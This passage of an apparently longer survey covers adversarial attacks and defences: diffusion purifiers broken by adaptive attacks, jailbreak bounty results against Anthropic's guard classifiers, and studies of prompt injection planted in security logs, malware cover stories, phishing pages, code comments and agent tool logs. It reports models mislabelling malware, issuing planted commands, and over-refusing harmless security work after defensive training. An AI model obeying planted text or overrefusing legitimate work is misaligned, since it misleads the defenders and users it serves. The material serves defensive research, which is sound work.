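The number α starts at 1 and falls as the noise builds up. The second stage removes the noise a little at a time, and an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining, labels the result.

An attacker might alter a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog. In most tests, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. DiffPure's usual setting for small photographs adds noise that typically changes each value by about 40, which obscures the attacker's change. The model then fills in fur and whiskers because its training images of cats had them, and nothing in its training leads it to restore the attacker's pattern.

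Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But noise also gradually erases the object in the image. In their experiments, more noise steadily lowered accuracy on clean images, while accuracy on attacked images rose at first and then fell.

The argument has two weaknesses. Random noise largely cancels out across an image, so a hostile pattern that runs consistently through thousands of colour values can survive noise that is much larger at any single point. The diffusion model is also a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it along with the classifier.

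### How DiffPure's score fell

Defense-GAN, a purifier from 2018, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It replaced each incoming image with the closest one the first network could produce. According to Nie and colleagues, purifiers of this kind usually did worse than adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. They did especially badly against attackers who knew the whole defence. One likely reason is that GANs often learn to produce only some kinds of image, so the closest match may show the wrong thing. When Nie and colleagues tested three newer GAN-based purifiers on attacked pictures of faces, the classifier got 11%, 26% and 75% of them right, compared with about 90% with DiffPure.

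On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier with DiffPure in front of it correctly labelled 70.6% of attacked images and 89.0% of clean ones. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size, without extra training data, correctly labelled 65.2% of attacked images. DiffPure did much better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

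Later researchers attacked the same purifier more carefully:

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | What was new in the test | Attacked images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Original evaluation | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | A better calculation of which changes help the attacker | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | The attack calculated through every denoising step | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Ten purifications, all of which must give the right label | 17.2% |
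| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes across the image, with a majority vote | 3.1% |

The tests used classifiers of two sizes and a few hundred images each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The overall fall is far too large to be explained by the difference in classifier size or the small number of images.

Nie and colleagues had tried to give the attacker full knowledge. Such an attacker calculates how each small change to the image would affect the final label, adjusts the image, and repeats. Calculating back through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so they used a method that needs less. That method is exact in theory, but it relies on a numerical approximation that can introduce errors. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated back through a copy of the purifier with fewer steps.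 In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the original method to 46.8% with theirs. Accuracy for GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. The purifiers hadn't changed, so the earlier figures were higher partly because the attack was weaker.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) calculated the attack through every denoising step instead of through a shortened copy of the process. They used 200 rounds of attack and averaged over 20 random purifications in each round. DiffPure scored 45.8%, and doubling either the rounds or the purifications made no real difference. This looked like the lowest score the attack could produce, but only when judged in the usual way, on a single purification of the finished image.

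DiffPure draws fresh noise each time it purifies an image, so the same attacked image can get the right label on one try and the wrong label on the next. Suppose each purification independently has a 90% chance of leading to the right label. Testing each image once would give an accuracy of about 90%, but ten tries on the same image would all lead to the right label only 35% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing once understates the risk from attackers who resubmit, such as a spammer who resends a blocked picture.

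Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier attack software and counted an image as lost if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 17.2%. Taking a majority vote among the ten raised it to 39.5%, so voting helps, though it requires purifying each image ten times. They then dropped the limit of 8 per colour value and let the attacker make smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, as long as a standard measure of visual similarity rated the picture as close to the original. Accuracy fell to 3.1% on CIFAR-10 even with voting, and to zero with all three classifiers tested on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

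Kassis and colleagues also offer a proof that a well-calculated attack works on the diffusion model as much as on the classifier, causing the diffusion model to generate an image of the wrong class. In the cat example, the purifier itself would generate an image of a dog.

Other work suggests that DiffPure does not work quite as its designers thought. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) says that most of these purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness makes an effective attack harder to find, and that they cannot remove hostile changes. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on attacked images fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they removed the randomness from the denoising stage. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purification rarely restores the original image and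 more often smooths the hostile change into a weaker one.

### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Plain diffusion purification no longer looks like a serious defence against an attacker who knows about it. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the smooth-change attack on a version of DiffPure and also measured 0% accuracy. Their own purifier adjusts the image repeatedly, using a strongly denoised copy to fix the overall structure and a lightly denoised copy to restore detail.

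The purifier scored 88.3% in the main test, but that test calculated the attack through a simplified version of it. It scored 71.1% in a test that used the full process, a different set of attacks and only 128 images. A second version, which includes a model of what hostile changes look like, trained on examples of attacks, scored 87.5% in the fuller test and 90.1% against the smooth-change attack, in trials of 64 images each.

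These are the best results so far, and Wesego and Rooshenas took more care over the attack than most designers of purifiers have. But they tested their own defence, as DiffPure's designers did. MimicDiffusion's designers had reported about 92.7% accuracy for their purifier. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack software had left out the only route by which the input affected the result. After they restored it, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote, and only 2.7% of images got the right label every time. A further weakness of the second version of the purifier in *TARO* is that its model of hostile changes depends on the attacks that supplied its training examples.

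Some evaluations still use attacks that ignore the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure and a newer purifier substantially restored accuracy on attacked images, but the attacks were designed without considering either purifier. That is a fair test of protection against hostile images already in circulation, but it gives little idea of what happens after an attacker learns which purifier is in use.

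### What a certificate guarantees

All these scores depend on how hard someone tried to break the defence. A certificate avoids this dependence by guaranteeing mathematically that no change below a stated size can alter the label. Certificates usually come from randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

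Most classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so it helps to clean each noisy copy of an input before classifying it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model for this and obtained better certified results than any earlier method over the ranges it compared. Its system has much the same components as DiffPure, but it counts labels over many noisy copies, which makes a proof of robustness possible.

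Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability of the most common label and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

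The formula works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the old and new clouds still mostly overlap. In the worst case, a shift of size *d* lowers *pA* by *d*/σ standard deviations and raises *pB* by the same amount. Here a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both labels to exactly 50%, so the original label stays ahead after any smaller shift.

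The radius R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by about 3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual test attack changes each value by 8 steps, which gives a total size of about 1.74, far outside the guarantee. On a larger picture with 150,000 values, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of less than half a step per value.

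More noise doesn't necessarily help. Doubling σ to 1 would double R if the probabilities stayed the same. But if the extra noise hid the subject enough that *pA* fell to 0.6 and *pB* rose to 0.4, R would be only about 0.25. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off as steep, with the method certifying only small attacks and lowering accuracy on legitimate images.

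The guarantee also does not ensure that the label is correct. A system that confidently calls the cat a dog can have a certificate for "dog", so researchers count only correct labels when they report certified accuracy. The guarantee does not cover a rotation, a change of lighting or a smooth distortion that exceeds the radius, even if a person would hardly notice it. There is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong, because the system estimates *pA* and *pB* from samples. Kassis and colleagues say this takes thousands of samples per image, which they consider too much computation for practical use. A certificate makes most sense when there are few images, the decision matters and the likely attack is a small change to pixel values.

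### Guard models trained from written rules

Language has no such convenient measure of distance, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. Developers therefore test guard models mainly by trying to break them. The most detailed public results come from Anthropic, whose Constitutional Classifiers protect Claude against jailbreaks meant to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

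In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example requests and answers, some permitted and some forbidden. Software then varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known styles of jailbreak. Finally, the developers train two guard models on these examples and a large collection of ordinary harmless text.

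One guard model checks the user's request before Claude answers. The other scores Claude's answer word by word as Claude writes it, and can stop it partway through. If a new threat emerges, the developers can edit the list and generate new training examples, which is quicker than collecting real ones.

Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to use.

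An improved version refused far less often. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, using questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against the protected system. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

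Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of the prototype's red-teaming prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input guard cut the rate to 2%, and adding both guards cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was much lower than 86%, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Attack success rates are hard to interpret without a description of the attacks, so the 0.5% result can't be ranked above the 4.4% one.

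In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. The guards worked for five days, but by the end four participants had got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. This is not surprising, because even a small failure rate makes some successes likely over many attempts. The participants also had advantages that real attackers lack, since an automatic marker told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic neither investigated suspicious users nor updated the guards during the week.

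Some of the weaknesses were outside the guard models. One apparently successful attack on the prototype came from a programming error that let text continue for up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the output guard had flagged it. Many of the prototype's best-scoring reports exploited the automatic marking scheme. In the public demonstration, the marking model refused to mark about 1% of submissions.

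### A cheaper guard with fewer refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Its predecessor judged requests and answers separately, and attackers had learned to exploit that separation.

Running a capable guard model on every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the final design has two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple formula applied to the numbers Claude calculates internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude calculates those numbers anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard model, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's false alarms use extra computing time but don't block anyone, because the probe only passes conversations on to the guard model.

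Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the guard model's than two guard models' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with the guard model worked better than combining two guard models. This benefit from using a different kind of checker is consistent with Ghanem's argument about shared blind spots.

They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

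| System | Found by red-teamers | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two guard models in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then guard model | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

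The large reduction in extra computing is easy to believe, and Anthropic puts the final system's figure at about 1%. The gain in security is less certain because red-teamers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the first generation, and attempts were independent, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also less certain because the questions, the payments and the protected model changed between tests.

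The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but the first-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The rate is low either way, but at 0.05% a service with a million requests a day would still refuse 500 of them. These refusals probably mostly affect people with legitimate scientific questions, since the probe flagged such questions more often than the guard models did.

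Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the official programme also found none for the earlier two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time they are willing to give, and a state agency or criminal group might have more skill and patience. Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks of its deployed classifiers, which at least lets testing continue as attackers improve.

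These results concern weapons information and don't apply directly to a guard that screens for malware. A low refusal rate is harder to reach there because defenders and attackers ask similar questions.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open alternative, a guard model whose weights anyone can download. Its developers also finalise a constitution before generating any training data. For each topic, the constitution lists behaviour to block and legitimate uses to allow, explicitly including defensive security analysis, journalism and support for victims. HaloGuard 1.0 screens only inputs, so it cannot catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

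A security team can measure an open guard on its own traffic and retrain it, which it cannot do with Anthropic's guard. But an attacker can also download an open guard and practise against it without rate limits, account bans or monitoring. Sharma and colleagues told red-teamers how their system was built but left some details out of the paper for security reasons. An evaluation of an open guard should assume that the attacker has full access to it.

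### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have broken many published defences, for images and for language models, by designing attacks for each one. A useful evaluation therefore sets limits on the attacker's knowledge and resources, then lets the attacker adapt within them. It also reports how much the defence worsens the system for ordinary users.

An attacker's knowledge can range from what they learn by sending inputs and watching the outputs to a complete copy of the system. For a defence that has to last, it is safest to assume full knowledge, because designs leak and a determined attacker can learn a lot from the outputs alone. A test that assumes less knowledge can still be reasonable if the assumption is stated. The early tests of DiffPure were misleading because they were presented as covering an attacker with full knowledge, but the attacks used faulty calculations.

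An attacker's budget includes the number of tries, computing power, working hours and, for images, the size and kind of change. DiffPure lost most of its remaining accuracy when Kassis and colleagues allowed ten tries, and nearly all of the rest when they allowed a different kind of change. Working hours are becoming a poor measure of the effort spent attacking guard models, since one person with automated tools can now send far more attempts in an hour than the volunteers of early 2025 could.

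Tests should report harm to ordinary use alongside the attack results, measured on the same version of the system at the same settings. A guard that refuses everything has a perfect detection rate. Anthropic's prototype had an excellent red-teaming result, but it turned away 44% of traffic. For a purifier, the equivalent figures are accuracy on clean images and the delay it adds. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use.

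A company choosing a guard for a customer-service chatbot could set the terms of its test in advance. It might give ten testers who know the guard's design 50,000 attempts over a month, with any software they like, and count only the successes they can repeat. It might also require the guard to wrongly refuse no more than 1 in 2,000 of last month's genuine requests. Checking that limit takes about 6,000 harmless requests, even if the guard refuses none of them.

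Proper testing is expensive, which helps to explain why designers so often skip it. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that took two days on two high-end graphics processors, even though the purifier was a weakened version with only nine denoising steps. The paper estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. Li and colleagues also found reliable testing expensive, but thought it worth the money to avoid a false sense of security.

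## Experiments that hide instructions in the evidence a model reads

A model that investigates attacks has to read text that attackers wrote, including the addresses in their web requests, the usernames in failed logins, phishing emails and the text stored inside malware. This text reaches the model through the same channel as the defender's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

An attacker can type an instruction into the username field of a payroll site's login page. The login fails, but the site logs the text, and a triage model later reads it. The attacker needs neither an account nor access to the logs. Security logs collect hostile text by design, whereas an attacker who plants text in a web page has to wait for somebody's assistant to open it.

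Planted text can contain an order to the model or false information, such as a note that an administrator has already approved the activity. In recent experiments, models mostly did not follow crude orders, but false information misled many of them.

### Text planted in security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and database break-ins. In each test they planted text in 120 malicious logs and left 80 harmless ones unchanged. The model had to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence made 48 conditions.

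The planted text was a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the system's own structure (such as a fake end to the log followed by a fake verdict), or a command made to look encoded. The simplest defence marked each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. A second defence added a filter for suspicious keywords, and a third instead added software that forced the answer into a few fixed options.

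Plain commands never changed a classification, even with no defence, though they corrupted 7% of undefended summaries and 9% of undefended recommendations. The commands made to look encoded never worked at all. The other two kinds of text were much more successful:

| Defence | False authority: labels | Summaries | Advice | Imitated structure: labels | Summaries | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
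| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Marked fields and fixed options | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

The undefended classifier mislabelled 68% of malicious logs that contained a false claim of authority. It could recognise these attacks, since it never mislabelled a log that contained a plain command. The false claims seem to have changed how it interpreted the evidence.

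Across all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed options, the strongest defence. These averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

Fixed options also did worse than marked fields alone against false authority in classification, 33% to 15%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restricted choice makes a model that has already accepted the false claim more likely to answer "benign". The software may also have turned some hesitant answers into "benign" when it forced them into a category. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the keyword filter and fixed options together, which might have done better than either alone.

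### Why summaries fared worst

A classifier only chooses a label, but a model writing a summary also decides which facts matter, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can influence each of these decisions. In one case, a web request contained an obvious database attack followed by a fake end to the log and a fake verdict, and the model described the request as routine traffic.

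Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as corrupted if it accepted the planted text, omitted the attack or wrongly concluded that nothing was wrong. Imitated structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, yet the recorded rate of explicit "benign" labels was zero. The zero presumably refers to formal labels, since the published example uses the word "benign" in a sentence. A monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed almost every successful attack, and an analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to open the log.

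These percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The model was small and is now old, and the logs lacked the clutter of real ones. The model also had no tools, so it couldn't check claims or do damage by acting on them. On the other hand, the attacker couldn't see the results and try again, as an adaptive attacker would.

Pandey and Bhujang also showed that such findings can quickly become outdated. They built a simple simulation of a model from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that plain commands would hide 92% of malicious logs from an undefended classifier, but the real figure was zero.

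### Malware with a cover story

Stronger models also resist plain commands better than they resist false explanations. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious Windows programs without changing what the programs did. The text presented each program as part of a legitimate security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. A model then judged each program from its stored text and technical details, without running it.

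Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly classified 35 of the 50 unaltered programs as malicious. Direct commands changed none of those 35 verdicts to "benign", the cover story changed 30, and a vaguer claim that the program was an academic sample changed 14. The cover story worked because security products also monitor keystrokes, inspect other programs and start up with the computer.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 programs benign. But with the cover story added, GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a verdict less serious than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. These counts may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have rated some of them below "malicious" even without the cover story. Still, a SOC that handles its queue in order of severity could reach a downgraded program too late.

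The same approach was much less effective on 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini called 16 of them benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro downgraded one and Claude three. Many of these programs were built to take over routers and similar devices, which didn't fit the claim that they were security software. An attacker could presumably write a cover story that fits them better, so the low Linux figures may be due more to this particular story than to the models.

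### Phishing pages

A phishing page can contain text that a victim never sees but a model reads, for instance in the page's hidden code. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) made 2,000 pages by combining imitation login pages for ten well-known brands with 25 messages, each planted in eight different places. With a basic prompt, GPT-5 failed to flag 39.9% of them and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick failed to flag 84.7%. Both models had flagged every page without the added text.

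The most effective messages claimed that the page was for education, research or security training. They worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5. The claim is hard for a model to dismiss because companies do send their staff fake phishing pages as training.

Koide and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the model refused to answer or gave an answer that the software couldn't read. This is reasonable, because an attacker doesn't need a "safe" verdict if the system lets a page through whenever it gets no valid answer. A system could instead hold such pages for review, but an attacker could then flood the reviewers with them.

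The results were similar on 25 real phishing sites, where planted text worked against GPT-5 in 52.0% of cases. Koide and colleagues searched for phishing sites that already used this method and found no clear examples, so their study shows only that attackers could use it.

### Comments in source code

Programmers write comments to explain their code to other people, and the computer ignores them. A dishonest programmer could add a comment saying that the security team has approved a dangerous line. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that such comments had little effect on whether models detected flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, and gave eight models versions with honest, misleading or no comments. The misleading comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was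 statistically significant.

Thornton's result is encouraging, but 100 programs is too small a sample to detect modest effects reliably. If the comments had made a model miss five more programs and catch no others, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. Thornton also wrote each comment once and never revised it. *ALIBI* (2026), which describes a different method from Choi and colleagues' of the same name, reports that attackers do better when they use a detector's responses to refine their comments.

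Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) seems to contradict Thornton. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, added reassuring comments to 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive, and tested seven unnamed models on them. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts, but only 53.3% when the added comments made up less than 1% of a file. Detection rose to 99% when the comments made up more than a quarter of a file, apparently because so many reassurances looked suspicious.

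Much of this pattern could be due to file size. Cloudflare inserted set numbers of comments, so the comments made up a tiny share of large files and a large share of small ones. Models already did badly on large files, catching only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes but nearly all of those under 500 kilobytes. Better evidence of the comments' effect comes from one of the cheaper models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67% when Cloudflare added as few as 20 comments. The comments therefore fooled at least one model, but hiding malicious code in a large file of ordinary code worked better.

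The two studies also differ on whether to remove comments before a model reads the code. Cloudflare recommends it, while Thornton found that removing comments made weaker models worse at finding flaws, because honest comments had helped those models. Both may be right, since most comments in a company's own code are honest, whereas a script from an unknown customer may have been written entirely by an attacker.

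Thornton had more success when he gave the models a conventional static analyser's findings as points to check. They found 96.9% of flaws, including 47% of those they had previously missed. But he had already confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in his collection, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary code.

### When the model can run commands

A deceived model can do more damage if it has tools. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as assistants that investigate faults in cloud systems, a job close to incident response. He planted 32 hostile instructions in logs and similar records, many disguised as routine repair advice, and ran each five times. The test software intercepted the models' commands before they could take effect.

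When Shah told the models they could investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Some models resisted an obvious attack but followed one that looked like a company procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest.

Noticing an attack did not always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 72% of trials, yet issued some other dangerous command in 19%. It issued none in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably had some influence. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials, but also in 18% of the trials with harmless records, so its overall rate can't be attributed to the attacks.

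Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same instructions outside a log. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. A filter trained to detect suspicious commands can easily miss one in a log, because logs normally contain commands.

### Separating evidence from instructions

The most obvious defence is to tell the model which text is evidence and not to obey instructions in it. This helped in several experiments but never solved the problem. When Choi and colleagues warned Gemini that attackers control the text inside a program, the cover story still changed 15 of 35 verdicts to "benign", down from 29 in a parallel test without the warning. Every program in their study was malicious, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make Gemini distrust legitimate software.

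Koide and colleagues did measure that cost. They surrounded each page with markers that an attacker could not predict, warned the model about planted text, and gave it a list of well-known brands' genuine web addresses. Software then checked that the answer was in the right format. They also tested the models on 250 ordinary websites:

| Model | Attacks that worked, basic prompt | With defence | Harmless sites flagged, basic prompt | With defence |
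|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence worked very well for GPT-5, with almost no false alarms, and added about three seconds of processing per page. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, flagged a quarter of harmless sites and still missed more than a third of the attacks. The defence may therefore not work for an organisation that chooses a small model to save money. Even GPT-5 failed on 8.9% of the altered pages from real phishing sites, and a phisher can put the same text on thousands of pages.

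### Checking where evidence came from

If malware contains a false statement, a reliable program that extracts its text will copy the statement correctly, and a model may then treat it as the program's own finding. The harness can reduce this risk by recording who created each piece of evidence and who controlled its contents.

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this on harmless programs he built to contain misleading text. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 examined 16 programs with three analysis tools. All three tools reported evidence from the same source inside the program, and the models cited it to support a false claim about what the program could do.

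A simple rule that counted supporting records accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. A stricter rule that counted records from the same source only once rejected it in all 32, and still accepted all 32 true claims used for comparison. This is another case of safeguards that only appear to be independent. The stricter rule needs a complete record of where the evidence came from, so it can't detect a connection that the harness failed to record.

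The stricter rule wasn't enough by itself, because the models repeated the rejected claim elsewhere in their reports in all 32 cases. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having ordinary software write the final report using only the approved claims. This approach would also remove much of the freedom that made summaries so vulnerable in Pandey and Bhujang's test, but it would make the reports less flexible.

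Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite specific evidence for any benign verdict, but they did not test this. A benign verdict may be harder to check than a claim that a program does something, because no single record proves that nothing bad happened. An attacker can also supply evidence for the model to cite, as in Choi and colleagues' cover stories. The requirement would be most useful if the model had to cite something an attacker cannot simply write, such as a valid digital signature from the company that supposedly made the program.

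### Limiting what the model can do

Restrictions on tools work even if the attacker misleads the model. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, planted text led the two models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. Presenting the text clearly as data reduced this to 15 cases. Software outside the model then checked each proposal against what the analyst had authorised. It blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst.

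Shah found that telling models to report problems without fixing them cut the success rate of planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, where the commands still succeeded 30% of the time. Such an instruction is therefore not a reliable substitute for removing the tool.

These limits protect the organisation's systems, but not the model's judgement. GPT-4o mini had no tools in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, and false claims of authority still made it miss most of the attacks. If a SOC closes alerts based on the model's verdicts, those verdicts can do serious harm even if the model runs no commands.

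### The cost of training a model to resist

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. StruQ trains a model to recognise the markers that separate instructions from data, while SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that don't follow planted instructions. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report that training a model to ignore planted instructions can badly damage its ability to work as an agent. They tested small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging.

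| Model | Training against injection | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.0% |

Some defended models failed before they read any outside material. When asked to find a report in a folder, Llama 3 with SecAlign responded that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for that purpose. It kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

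The defended models also refused more harmless requests. The original Llama 3 refused none of 61 harmless technical prompts, but the StruQ version refused 70.5% and the SecAlign version 24.6%. Most of SecAlign's refusals were for prompts about security, and it refused 14 of those 31 prompts. This would be a serious problem in a SOC, where words such as "bypass" and "override" appear in ordinary work.

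Li and Zhao designed their prompts to expose failures. They defined the harmless group as prompts that an original model answers and a defended one refuses. They also chose 160 of the 289 hostile prompts because an original model had refused them and a defended one had complied. The drop that training caused in Llama 3's detection of attacks, from 82.7% to as low as 26.7%, is therefore partly a result of how they picked the prompts. It shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

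The task results are stronger evidence, because the 97 tasks came from an existing benchmark, but they vary too much to show that resistance generally ruins agents. Meta SecAlign completed nearly as many tasks as the original Llama 3 and refused only 0.2% of harmless prompts in its own test. StruQ's first action failed on 77% of tasks with Llama 3, yet the model went on to complete 80% of them, so it recovered from many of those failures.

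Li and Zhao expect the underlying problem to affect larger models too, though they tested none. Shah's results suggest that resisting planted commands doesn't have to make a model less capable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued one and could still use its tools. Its training to resist them may still have made it less capable, but nobody outside Anthropic can compare it with a version that lacks the training.

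### Poisoned training data and reference material

Text planted in a log affects the model only while it is reading that text, but an attacker who corrupts the training data may influence every later case, or only those that contain a chosen trigger. Thornton cites earlier research, including the TrojanPuzzle attack, in which hostile examples hidden in comments and documentation taught models to write unsafe code. He notes that such attacks have mostly targeted models that write code, so they are weak evidence about models that look for flaws or intrusions.

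Attackers can also corrupt the reference material that a defending model looks up, such as past incident reports or lists of trusted websites. If a phisher got a false address onto the list of trusted websites used by Koide and colleagues' defence, it would help the phishing page pass as legitimate. Removing the entry would fix this, whereas a model with poisoned training data might need retraining.

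A model's own notes can become such a source if it saves an attacker's claim and later reads it back as fact. Santos-Grueiro labelled 16 such notes as unconfirmed, and the labels survived storage and retrieval. But neither of the two models tested tried to treat an unconfirmed note as fact without new evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether the safeguard would block such an attempt.

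## Studies of human supervision and rules on a model's authority

Most defensive systems leave the final decision to a person. This protects an organisation only if the person notices the model's mistakes. Most trials have instead measured whether people work faster and give more correct answers with a model, which they usually do. But when Microsoft deliberately showed analysts wrong verdicts, many accepted them.

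### Microsoft's first trials

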